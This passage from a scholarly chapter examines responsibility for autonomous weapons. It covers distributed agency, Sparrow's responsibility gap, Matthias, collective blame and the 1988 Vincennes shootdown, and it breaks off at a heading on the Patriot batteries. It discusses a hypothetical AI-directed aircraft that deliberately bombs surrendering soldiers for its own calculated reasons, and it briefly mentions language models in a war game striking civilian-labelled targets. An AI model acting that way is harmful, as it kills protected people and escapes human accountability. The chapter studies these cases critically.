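Weber and Suchman look for an alternative in feminist science studies, especially in the work of Karen Barad, a theorist trained as a physicist. Barad starts from Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which light behaves as a wave in one experimental set-up and as particles in another, and it makes no sense to ask which it was apart from any set-up. Barad extends this to everything else, arguing that things get their boundaries and powers from what goes on between them, rather than existing first and then interacting. Barad calls this "intra-action". Suchman, in *Agencies in Technology Design*, takes as her motto Barad's sentence that agency "is not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world". Ruvalcaba de la Garza, in a note on *Posthumanist Performativity*, puts Barad's idea more simply, writing that agency is "always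 related".

A drone's sensor operator can pick out a lorry at night from several kilometres up. She would see nothing without the infrared camera, which produces only patches of light and dark unless someone is looking for lorries. It would therefore be odd to ask how much of the ability is hers and how much is the camera's. Her role also exists only because of the drone, the data link and the training course.

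The physics of light gives this claim about people little support. The claim has to rest on cases like the operator or the photocopier users, but it is plausible without the physics. Suchman calls such an arrangement a configuration, meaning the particular people, machines, procedures and institutions that together make certain actions possible. She told the Geneva meeting that the key question about any configuration is what conditions it offers for human responsibility.

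Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line*, a blog post that introduces the chapter, quotes a New York Times report on an experimental anti-ship missile that a B-1 bomber launched off southern California. Pilots directed the missile at first. Halfway to its destination it cut its link with them, then picked one of three ships and struck a 260-foot unmanned freighter. The newspaper wrote that the missile "decided" which ship to attack. The Pentagon called the weapon only semi-autonomous and argued that people were sufficiently represented in its targeting decisions. Officials and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, declined to explain how the missile chose its target because that information was classified.

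Both sides in that dispute were trying to measure a property of the missile itself. Weber and Suchman would look at the whole test, including the programmers who described the target in code and the planners who chose a stretch of sea and put three ships in it. With the same software, the missile might be a very different weapon in a strait full of ferries.

The four questions about shared control apply to the test in the same way. The test's planners set the goal. Programmers had interpreted the situation in advance, in general terms, and the software then applied their work to three actual ships. Once the link was down, it seems nobody could stop the attack. Nobody had to answer for attacking an empty freighter, but if there had been a crew, the secrecy about how the missile selected its target would have made it hard for outsiders to find out who should be held responsible.

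Only the first question has a clear answer in the roadmaps: people supply the goals. In the passages that Suchman and Weber quote, the machine does the interpreting, and the 2013 edition presents acting "without human interaction" as progress, which leaves little room for refusal. Neither passage identifies who would answer for a mistake.

### The double demand

Weber and Suchman close the chapter by arguing that readers should recognise "the inseparability of human-machine agencies" in modern warfare, but that politics, law and ethics must still mark out human agency and responsibility. Their model is feminist work that dismantles a distinction while recognising its effects. For example, a sociologist may believe that social practice produces gender roles and still count how many women a firm promotes, because the categories affect people's pay.

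In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, a blog post written while the chapter was in press, Suchman (2015) argues that "precisely because" our capacities are increasingly inseparable from our technologies, there is an urgent need to bring human deliberation back into matters of life and death. This argument needs another premise, because someone could accept the inseparability and conclude that there is no point in looking for a deliberating human any more. Suchman supplies that premise in her Geneva briefing, where she says that the law of war requires somebody to be accountable, and that some configurations leave a person able to judge while others make judgment impossible.

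Whether the two demands are consistent depends on what "inseparable" means. Suppose two movers carry a wardrobe downstairs and drop it on a neighbour. Neither could have lifted it alone, and nobody can say how much of the lifting each did. But we can still find out that one of them let go to answer his phone. Their actions were inseparable in producing the result, yet each mover can be held responsible for particular things he did. If Weber and Suchman mean this kind of inseparability, their demands are consistent.

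They fit less well on a stronger reading, which holds that people have no capacities at all apart from the arrangements they are in. On that reading, the mover who let go would not be a separate agent whom we could blame. Picking him out would be a convention, and it would be unclear why we should pick out people rather than straps and staircases. Some of Barad's formulations suggest this reading. The dispute resembles the one about whether social relations cause a person's autonomy or constitute it, and here too the causal version is enough for the practical purpose. The case against autonomous weapons requires only the premise that a configuration can give people the means to judge or take them away.

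It also helps to treat people and machines as unequal. Jens Hälterlein and Weber (2024), in *Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages*, describe the relationship as reciprocal but asymmetrical, since a machine can register human behaviour only within the framework that its programming defines. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, a study of therapy rather than war, drop this asymmetry and attribute both intended and determined forms of action to both parties. If a machine's purposes count in the same way as a person's, it is hard to explain why only the person should stand trial.

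So the double demand is consistent on the weaker reading, but it is incomplete because it requires us to mark out human responsibility without specifying whose. Eight years after the chapter, Hälterlein and Weber concede that it is an "open question" how to think about human responsibility while holding that people are inseparable from the network around them.

### Does spreading agency excuse commanders?

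This view could give commanders a convenient excuse. The judges at Nuremberg insisted that men, not abstract entities, commit crimes, and a configuration sounds much like an abstract entity. Suppose a colonel fields a targeting system that strikes a wedding. He can point to the contractor who trained the software, the analyst who adjusted it and the ministry that bought it, and everything he says about them may be true. His own share of the responsibility seems smaller as the arrangement includes more people and machines.

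Hälterlein and Weber describe a demonstrator built for the Future Combat Air System, a European project to link a new fighter, drones and a shared data network from about 2040. The demonstrator simulates software that recommends targets. In one scenario, the screen shows an aerial view in which the software has labelled an object as a Russian Pantsir air defence vehicle, with a probability of 83 per cent. Red squares mark its "cannon" and "radar", green ticks appear beside the rules of engagement and signals intelligence, and the operator can click buttons to investigate further.

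Operators who run every available check on every object lose most of the speed the software is meant to provide, but if they skip the checks, they have to trust the software. The checks may not help much, because a red square around a radar does not show why the software identified that shape as a radar. Somebody also has to choose the probability above which the software highlights an object. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also marks more objects that are not targets. Hälterlein and Weber conclude that it seems "inappropriate to hold human operators fully responsible" for the resulting errors.

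That conclusion covers only operators, though. The best reply to the objection starts with the commanders and officials who shape the system's configuration, including its threshold, how many seconds the operator gets, and whether it is used in open country or above a busy street. They can answer for how they shaped it even if nobody can isolate their share of a particular shot. Armies already accept this for human failings. A commander who sends exhausted crews on a night attack answers for sending them, although the crews make the mistakes. Sharing blame with others does not reduce it either, just as two people who plan a murder together are not each half guilty.

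The reply is enough to stop the colonel from using the software as an excuse. It works less well if he could not have known how the arrangement would behave, or if no single decision was bad. A weapon programme may run for fifteen years and involve hundreds of people who each make a small, reasonable choice. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it existed in bureaucracies long before anyone wrote about configurations. Weber and Suchman's view describes the problem accurately but doesn't solve it.

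Some writers think the older picture needs no such revision. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places artificial intelligence in a line that runs from long-range artillery through strategic bombing to precision weapons, each of which put more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. On this account, artificial intelligence speeds up the trend without fundamentally altering "the moral structure that governs it". One weakness of the comparison is that somebody chose the coordinates for the gunner who cannot see whom he hits ten miles away, whereas the missile off California selected one of three ships after its link was cut.

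*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) addresses that difference more directly by distinguishing systems that extend a user's will from systems onto which the user offloads it. On this view, even an unsupervised weapon can remain under meaningful human control if it extends the will of the people who use and deploy it. A commander who launches a missile at a radar station she has identified seems to be extending her will, whereas one who tells a system to deal with any threats in a district is leaving part of the decision to it. The distinction gives an inquiry a way to identify the responsible person, which the idea of a configuration does not. It will be hard to apply when the commander had only a vague idea of what she wanted, and an inquiry would then have to return to Suchman's question about what the arrangement allowed her to know.

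### The engineers' own doubts

Meanwhile, people inside military engineering had come to distrust the self-directed machine for practical reasons. In July 2012, between the two roadmaps, the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported on autonomy. The board wanted the armed forces to use more of it. It found that poor design, badly coordinated research and urgent deployments held unmanned systems back. The deployments left too little time to work out training.

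The board defines autonomy as what allows a system to perform a particular action automatically, or to govern itself "within specified boundaries". A briefing by the Autonomy COI (2015), a Pentagon research group, repeats this definition. Autonomy here belongs to an action, and someone has to specify its limits. The board also advised the Pentagon to stop ranking machines by level of autonomy, as the 2011 roadmap had done. It wanted programme managers to ask which people a system would affect, from a vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, how responsibility would shift between people and machines during a mission, and what each design would give up. It told commanders that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is, which is consistent with Weber and Suchman's view.

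The report prompted an essay by Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). Three of the myths are that levels of autonomy give a sound basis for roadmaps, that autonomy is a "widget" that a contractor can deliver as a separate component, and that autonomous systems are autonomous. They argue that no machine copes with every situation, and that even a very simple one will look autonomous if somebody narrows its task and surroundings enough.

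Bradshaw and colleagues also split autonomy into two dimensions. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. People will tend to trust a machine too much if it has more freedom than competence, and they will underuse it if the reverse is true. If it has plenty of both, its human partners may not understand what it is doing. By this standard, the 2011 roadmap's term "self-directed" describes only a machine's freedom from control, and a buyer also needs to know how well it can take care of itself.

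In *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), Schraagen proposes a replacement concept based on the work of Herbert Simon. Simon argued that people are never perfectly rational, but build a simplified model of their situation and behave reasonably within it. Schraagen thinks the autonomy of machines is limited in a similar way. He takes his ideal from the engineer David Kaber, for whom an autonomous agent must be able to survive in its environment, perform without help, and set its own goals and strategy. No existing weapon meets that standard. The Phalanx, a gun designed in the 1970s to defend ships against incoming missiles, works without help once a sailor has switched it on, but it will destroy any object that matches the approach angles and speeds its operators have set, even a friendly one.

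Schraagen then distinguishes two things that the roadmaps treat as one. Platform autonomy is a weapon's ability to select and engage targets after activation. The confusingly named "mission autonomy" is the human work of deciding what the weapon is for and what limits it must operate within. In a planned campaign, hundreds of people can spend months on this. He thinks blaming the last operator is like blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by the hospital's working practices. In his view, we should look to the organisation instead, which leaves the line of accountability no less clear.

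Schraagen does little to show that it stays clear. Involving hundreds of people over several months raises the problem of many hands again. The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that people may program a weapon to target enemy combatants, but the machine later picks a particular man, and their earlier control is not control over that choice. Schraagen answers that testing should have revealed any behavior the programmers did not intend, and that commanders should not use a weapon that behaves that way. But this answer needs better tests than he believes anyone can run. Later in the chapter he warns that surprise is "continuous and ever-present" and that test conditions may not resemble the conditions of use. He imagines a coalition commander who has to rely on a system tested in another country and decide with fundamentally incomplete knowledge.

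Part of his scepticism about "killer robots" is also outdated. He compares them to self-driving cars, which he says had cost more than $100 billion and delivered little. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. His argument does not depend on the comparison, however, because a more capable machine would still work within limits that people had set.

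Schraagen and Suchman agree that autonomy is not a property of the machine alone, but they disagree about whether to ban autonomous weapons. Schraagen thinks a ban is unnecessary because people can fix the boundaries before activation, while Suchman thinks it is necessary because nobody can specify beforehand who counts as a civilian. Their dispute is over how much a rule can settle in advance. The claim that agency is shared is compatible with either policy, so choosing between them requires other grounds.

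Schraagen treats shared control mainly as something to manage through good design and testing. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues instead that distributed agency raises foundational operational, ethical and legal challenges, which governments should not treat as "straightforward problems to solve".

### From self-direction to teams

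The Pentagon's vocabulary changed after 2013. The next edition of its roadmap, for 2017 to 2042, had four themes, including autonomy and human–machine collaboration, according to Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018). A Joint Staff definition, which Olson (2019) presented at an arms fair in London, calls autonomy the "level of independence that humans grant a system". The definition now presents people as the source of the machine's freedom, although its next sentence goes back to "self-governing". The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* describes a team in which functions and awareness of the situation flow "smoothly, simply, and seamlessly" between airmen and machines.

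A seamless flow may be undesirable, because an operator must notice when a recommendation reaches her to be able to object to it. Suchman had raised a related difficulty in Geneva, arguing that teaming preserves human control only if the design leaves people enough time to judge, and that leaving this time limits how far an army can automate.

Suchman restated her position in an interview with the media scholar Caja Thimm, saying that no machine acts outside of relations with humans, a remark that gives the interview its title (Suchman and Thimm, 2024). Taken literally, this rules out the self-directed machine of 2011. Even the missile that cut its link off the California coast was acting on a description that programmers had written, in an area that planners had chosen.

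The remark is about machines' dependence on people, which is a much weaker condition than control by them. A landmine depends on whoever made and buried it, but they have no say over who steps on it years later. People who want autonomous weapons could still use the remark to argue that every machine is already under human control, and Schraagen's argument comes close to this. In *l/legal War*, Suchman (2025) returns to her Geneva testimony and widens the question from the legality of particular weapons to the ways of thinking about war that sustain militarism. She also considers how people might challenge those ways of thinking through democratic government as well as arms control.

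## Sparrow's surrendering soldiers and the question of who answers

A machine that could act on its own, as the roadmaps imagined, could also commit what would normally count as a war crime. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, asks whom we could put on trial for it. He was writing about the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a project to field a largely robotic ground force by 2012, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. His central case is a thought experiment about an aircraft far more capable than anything in that project.

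### The bombing and the argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. He stipulates that the aircraft had full knowledge of the situation, with no targeting error or confusion in its orders, and that it had reasons for the bombing. He suggests that it might have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops, or that it might have wanted revenge for destroyed robots. In a note he explains that such reasons might be no more than the result of weighing objectives the army had programmed, such as preserving its own strength and lowering enemy morale.

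These details rule out blaming a faulty part or a criminal order. Because the aircraft didn't mistake the soldiers for a threat, its failure was one of restraint, like that of the language models in Drinkall's war game that struck targets already labelled as civilian. Sparrow then argues roughly as follows.

1. An army fights justly only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the people it kills.
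2. We cannot fairly hold the programmers responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does, because they could neither predict nor control its choice.
3. We cannot fairly hold the commander responsible, because the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because nothing we did to it would be punishment.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
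6. So it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly by appealing to respect. He argues that if nobody will answer for killing an enemy soldier, we are treating that soldier like vermin. The soldier's family, he adds, is entitled to know who was responsible and why. An army also can't prosecute war criminals it can't identify. He accepts that some deaths in any war are accidents for which nobody is to blame. His premise rules out a weapon only if it typically leaves nobody responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines do this because nobody decides who will step on them.

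The premise may rule out too much. Sparrow concedes in a note that we usually blame whoever uses a weapon of mass destruction for all the deaths it causes. We could treat the officer who lays a minefield the same way. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies to a later article in which Sparrow again argued from respect for enemy combatants. It contends that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. An artillery crew firing over a hill doesn't know whom it is killing either.

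Sparrow gives two reasons why the programmers may not be to blame. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took the risk. A machine that learns may also come to act more on its experience than on its original program, and blaming its programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible. A commander who orders long-range shelling is responsible for shells that land off target, so perhaps he is also responsible for a robot that goes astray. Sparrow replies that this treats autonomy as a kind of inaccuracy, although armies want these weapons because they expect them to be more reliable. If the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander would be held responsible for a choice he did not make.

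Sparrow thinks that docking a machine's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy, or to remorse if we later found it innocent. Such a machine would be a person, so sending it to war would no longer spare us the loss of soldiers. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this premise, but most of Sparrow's critics accept it and look for a responsible human instead.

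### Child soldiers and authorship

Sparrow's conclusion seems paradoxical, because the machine is autonomous enough to relieve people of responsibility but not enough to be responsible itself. He compares it to a child soldier. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that his commander does not control, but he doesn't understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks children fall between a rifle, whose user is responsible for its effects, and an adult, who is responsible for his own actions. He thinks autonomous weapons may also fall between the two for the foreseeable future.

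Liberal autonomy makes this middle position possible. Sparrow writes that the actions of autonomous agents "originate in them and reflect their ends", and infers that nobody else can be responsible for those actions. By this reasoning, anyone else's authorship of the bombing decreases as the aircraft's increases.

But one person's authorship doesn't normally clear everybody else. Someone who hires a killer is guilty of murder even though the killer acted freely. Sparrow admits in a note that he has oversimplified, since other people can share responsibility by helping or by creating the circumstances, but he maintains that authorship stops us from attributing the act itself to them. The commander still authored the decision to send the aircraft, and Sparrow needs to show that this isn't enough to make him answerable for the deaths.

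The aircraft also seems unlikely to be an author in the liberal sense. Sparrow says that fully autonomous agents have in some sense chosen their own ends. The aircraft weighs enemy morale against the burden of guarding prisoners, but somebody gave it the ends it pursues, unless its learning has changed them a great deal.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Matthias had described a similar problem three years earlier, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), without relying on authorship. Later writers usually treat the two papers as one position, but Sparrow may well have reached his argument independently. He doesn't cite Matthias or use the term "responsibility gap", and he was working on the subject by April 2002, when the manager of Future Combat Systems assured him by email that people would approve any use of lethal force.

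Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual divides this control between manufacturer and user. If I burn my house down with a candle, I am responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

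This division no longer works when a machine changes its own rules during use. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and it isn't a defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias adds that good overall statistics don't show who is responsible for a particular failure. He calls this kind of case a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over what the machine did to take responsibility for it.

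In a responsibility gap, investigators who knew everything would still find nobody to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, as a contrasting case. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the design was poor. There was plenty of blame, though investigators had trouble dividing it.

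Many current systems do most of their learning before anyone uses them, which weakens Matthias's point about machines that keep learning while in use. He also argued that the designers of a neural network do not write its rules and can't simply read them from the network, which is still largely true. Unlike Sparrow, who thinks armies should not deploy learning machines, Matthias thinks society can't give them up and must adapt its morality and law to them.

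### Three people and one aircraft

The replies to Sparrow are easier to compare if the bombing involves particular people. Suppose Ruth Nolan led the team that trained the aircraft. In 2,000 simulated missions, it attacked surrendering troops four times, always when few friendly soldiers were nearby to guard prisoners. Nolan offered to block all attacks on people showing a white flag, but the army refused because it expected the enemy to fake surrenders. She put a warning in the handbook instead.

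Colonel Peter Dreyer read the warning, then sent the aircraft after a beaten column that was likely to surrender, although he had a piloted jet available. Sergeant Joan Tully watched the video feed, but nobody had shown her the warning. The aircraft gave her eight seconds to abort the attack. She noticed the white cloths after six and pressed the button too late.

Dreyer set the mission's goal, and Nolan's team set the weights the aircraft used to pursue it. The aircraft interpreted the scene. Tully could stop the attack in theory, but she had only nominal human control, in which a person formally decides without the time, information or mental capacity to judge. Sparrow anticipated a similar difficulty with fighter pilots who rely on a computer to mark other planes as friend or foe. The real chances to prevent the bombing came earlier, when the army turned down Nolan's block and when Dreyer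 chose the aircraft over the jet.

Responsibility is harder to assign in a second version of the story. Nolan's tests were as thorough as anybody knew how to make them, and the aircraft did not attack surrendering troops in any simulation. It learned to attack them after several weeks in the field, so Dreyer had no warning to read.

### Does the machine's autonomy displace anyone?

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), Deborah Johnson argues that talk of a responsibility gap rests on false assumptions about technology and responsibility. She points out that machines for which nobody is responsible are speculation about the future, and that such speculation can influence what people build. Merel Noorman, who has worked with Johnson on military robots, writes in *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) that people settle who is responsible for a robot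 through continuing negotiations, including over what the robot should do.

Their reply relies on the distinction between what philosophers and engineers mean by autonomy, which Noorman also draws in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). Only autonomy in the philosopher's sense could make the aircraft responsible for the bombing. Calling a machine's independence "autonomy" is a metaphor that draws attention away from the people who decided what the machine would do and within what limits.

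In the first version of the story, this seems right. The aircraft's "reasons" for the bombing were weights that Nolan's team had chosen and the army had accepted. In the handbook, the designer passed the problem of surrender to the commander, and Dreyer took it on. Both designer and commander were still involved, even though the aircraft acted independently.

The reply works less well against Matthias, whose argument requires only that nobody could predict or control what the aircraft did, not that it had motives of its own. In the second version, Nolan can agree that her aircraft is no more a moral agent than a lift and still ask what she should have done differently. Sparrow could also accept much of the reply. He says that existing weapons with limited independence raise no new ethical problem, and his argument concerns what would follow if machines acquired more independence.

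Negotiation is also a weak basis for assigning responsibility because some parties have more power than others. The army could adopt a rule that whoever holds the abort button answers for the aircraft, and Tully would then be blamed for a massacre she had two seconds to prevent. Noorman's account can explain how such a rule comes about. But to call the rule unfair, we have to consider what Tully knew and could have done, which brings back the control requirement that Matthias started from.

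### The commander who took the risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects that requirement, at least as Matthias and Sparrow state it. Suppose a driver knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. He had no control over the car when he hit her, but we may still hold him responsible because he knew the risk and chose to take it. On this account, people are responsible for a harm if they helped cause it, could weigh the decision, and knew or should have known what might follow.

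Dreyer meets all three conditions. He did not know when or where the aircraft would attack surrendering soldiers, but he knew that it might, and he could have sent a jet instead. The chapter also uses Sparrow's child soldier example against his argument. When a child with a rifle kills civilians, most of us blame the officer who gave him the rifle rather than conclude that nobody is responsible.

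Sparrow answers that it would be unfair to blame the officer for something he didn't control. That is unconvincing in the first version, because Dreyer did control whether the aircraft flew. But we still need to establish what he is guilty of. The epileptic driver was reckless, but nobody would convict him of deliberately running the cyclist down. Dreyer was reckless too, whereas a pilot who dropped the same bombs in full knowledge would have committed murder. If the aircraft killed the soldiers deliberately, Dreyer's guilt for recklessness doesn't cover the deliberate killing.

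A defender could reply that there was no deliberate killing, because the aircraft cannot intend anything in the morally relevant sense. On this view, Dreyer's recklessness caused the deaths, and he answers for all of them. This is plausible, but the case against Dreyer then depends on Johnson and Noorman's claim about the machine.

It would also be hard to hold Dreyer responsible under criminal law. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an aircraft can't commit one. A prosecutor would probably have to charge Dreyer with a crime of his own.

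The most serious objection is that the risk may have been worth taking. In Nolan's simulations, the aircraft attacked surrendering troops once in every 500 missions. Suppose human crews had done so once in every 200. Dreyer could then say that he chose the aircraft to protect prisoners, and it would be hard to call him reckless. Fewer surrendering soldiers would die, but there may be nobody to put on trial when the aircraft kills them, whereas a human crew could be tried for the same crime.

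The second version also leaves a gap, unless Dreyer should have foreseen that the aircraft might learn such behaviour. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm. It argues that this need not be a moral disaster, because engineers can prevent a repetition by correcting the software, and people can honour the dead in other ways, such as a funeral. The point about prevention is good if the engineers can find the fault. A funeral helps less, because the dead soldiers' own side would hold it, and their families would not learn from it why the other side killed them.

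Johnson describes a proposal by Santoro and colleagues to drop the requirement of fault. They point out that the law already holds people liable for some harms they couldn't control. Such strict liability is a sensible way to make a manufacturer or a government pay compensation, but convicting Dreyer of a war crime on the same basis would be the injustice to officers that Sparrow warns about.

### Making the group answer

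If no individual deserves the blame, perhaps the group does. Toni Erskine (2024) argues in *AI and the future of IR* that formal organisations such as states can be moral agents because they can deliberate, reflect on their reasons and act on the result. She thinks that present-day machines can't do this and that they remain tools of the people and states that use them. Some defenders of collective responsibility give the machine a larger role by allowing it to contribute to a group's decisions, much as a psychopath could sit on a committee without feeling the force of moral reasons. The group as a whole still responds to those reasons and bears the responsibility.

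The philosopher Philip Pettit has shown how a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose a board of three had to approve the aircraft, and its rules required a majority on each of three questions.

| Member | Is it accurate enough? | Is the risk to surrendering troops acceptable? | Can the operator abort in time? | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan | Yes | No | Yes | Do not deploy |
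| Dreyer | Yes | Yes | No | Do not deploy |
| Legal adviser | No | Yes | Yes | Do not deploy |
| Board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deploy |

The board sent the aircraft up even though each member would have kept it on the ground. Pettit concludes that we can't blame any of the three individually. Defenders of collective responsibility would blame the board, which might have to apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures. The group includes only people who took part in the decision or could have stopped it, so it probably wouldn't include Tully, who knew nothing about it. If Dreyer had released the aircraft alone and with no oversight, there would be no group to blame, and he would answer for it as he would for turning attack dogs loose.

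Critics object that penalties on a group hurt people who did nothing wrong. Defenders distinguish blaming the group from the burdens that individuals bear as a result. A murderer's children suffer when he goes to prison, yet we still punish murderers. This is a fair answer about bystanders, but the members of the board are in a different position because the penalty reaches them as members, not incidentally.

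Sparrow's fourth premise makes their position worse. He excludes the machine because it can't suffer, but a board can suffer only through its members. If Nolan, Dreyer and the adviser suffer for a result that none of them controlled, they are in the same situation as the commander Sparrow wanted to protect. If they don't suffer, nobody has been punished in his sense.

The solution is to stop assuming that being responsible always means being open to punishment. A board can admit fault, explain its reasons and repair some of the damage, which is much of what Sparrow thinks the families are entitled to, while the aircraft could at most output its calculations. This changes his first premise to require someone who can answer for the deaths, whether or not anyone deserves to suffer for them.

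An army might rely on this arrangement too much, since paying compensation as a body is easier than putting a colonel on trial. The same worry arose about commanders who blame a whole configuration of people and machines. In the first version of the story, any penalty on the board should therefore be in addition to Dreyer's own. In the second version, a penalty on the board may be the only one available, if the board's procedures were at fault.

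Even Pettit's voting puzzle doesn't fully clear the members of responsibility, because each of the three could see how the vote would turn out and could have objected before the board announced its decision. Dreyer, who believed Tully would not have time to abort, still had to give the order to launch.

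## Two air defence errors, the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot in 2003

Air defence crews have shared control with machines for decades, because an incoming missile may leave them only a minute or two to react. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computers had the aircraft's height right, but the crew got it wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April. In both cases the crews believed incorrect information from their computers.

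### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf to protect shipping during the Iran-Iraq War. It carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers that track many aircraft at once. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked another American warship, USS Stark, by mistake in May 1987, commanders told captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

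US Central Command, which was in charge of American forces in the Gulf, ordered an inquiry under one of its own staff officers, Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). At 06:43 GMT the Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on Iranian gunboats, after one of the boats had shot at the cruiser's helicopter. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft.

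| Time (GMT) | Recorded distance and altitude | What happened on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 ft | The crew labels the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 nautical miles, 4,000 ft | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 nautical miles, 6,160 ft | A crewman reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 nautical miles, 7,000 ft | The ship tells its commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
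| 06:52 | 20 nautical miles, about 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 nautical miles, 11,230 ft | Soon afterwards, reports begin that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 nautical miles, 12,400 ft | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 nautical miles, 12,950 ft | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 nautical miles, 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

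The airliner climbed throughout its flight and stayed inside its air corridor, and its transponder (the device that answers a radar's query with a code) sent the code that the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned.

The misidentification of the airliner as an F-14 began with a separate display for querying transponders. The crewman using it saw a reply in a military mode, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He had to manually set the distance from which the display picked up replies, and this setting did not update as the aircraft he had selected moved. Fogarty's team concluded that he had left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The main Aegis system never linked that code to the airliner.

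Most of the people in the ship's combat information centre now thought the aircraft was a fighter. One officer, who could see it slowly climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to show that he had heard. He was also fighting the gunboats, one of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks.

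When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the crewman who kept the senior officers informed over an internal voice circuit began reporting that it was descending and gaining speed, and by the end he was shouting. His console would have shown the altitude rising. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats had the same figures on his own console but passed the report on without checking it. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching large screens that could not show altitude in real time. He turned the key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

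### Why the crew thought the aircraft was diving

The tapes contradicted the witnesses so clearly that Fogarty asked the Navy's medical corps for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They attributed the discrepancy to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is already sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Garfinkel's students did something similar, without the stress of combat, when they found good advice in random answers. Fogarty also allowed for simpler errors. The crewman may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and others may have mistaken it for the altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his display.

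The testimony can't settle which explanation is right, because some of what the crew remembered happened after the missiles hit. For example, an air controller remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which was its height 33 seconds after the impact, as it fell into the sea.

The officers who reviewed the case also disagreed about how much the error mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He wrote that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and that Rogers was entitled to suspect this one until somebody proved otherwise.

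If Crowe was right, the crew might still have killed the passengers had it read its consoles perfectly, and the problem was what Rogers was allowed to presume. A standing directive required American ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The rules of engagement still required them to identify an aircraft positively before firing, unless it showed hostile intent, but Rogers took the aircraft's failure to answer the radio as a sign of hostile intent. The pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the distress frequency. Protocol I requires the opposite presumption, that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Crist ordered his staff to correct the directive.

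A second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Some of its crew recognised it as a regular Iranian passenger flight, and the captain judged it to be no threat. His job was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not in a gunfight. But his judgement makes it harder to believe that nobody could have judged the aircraft correctly in the time available.

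### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

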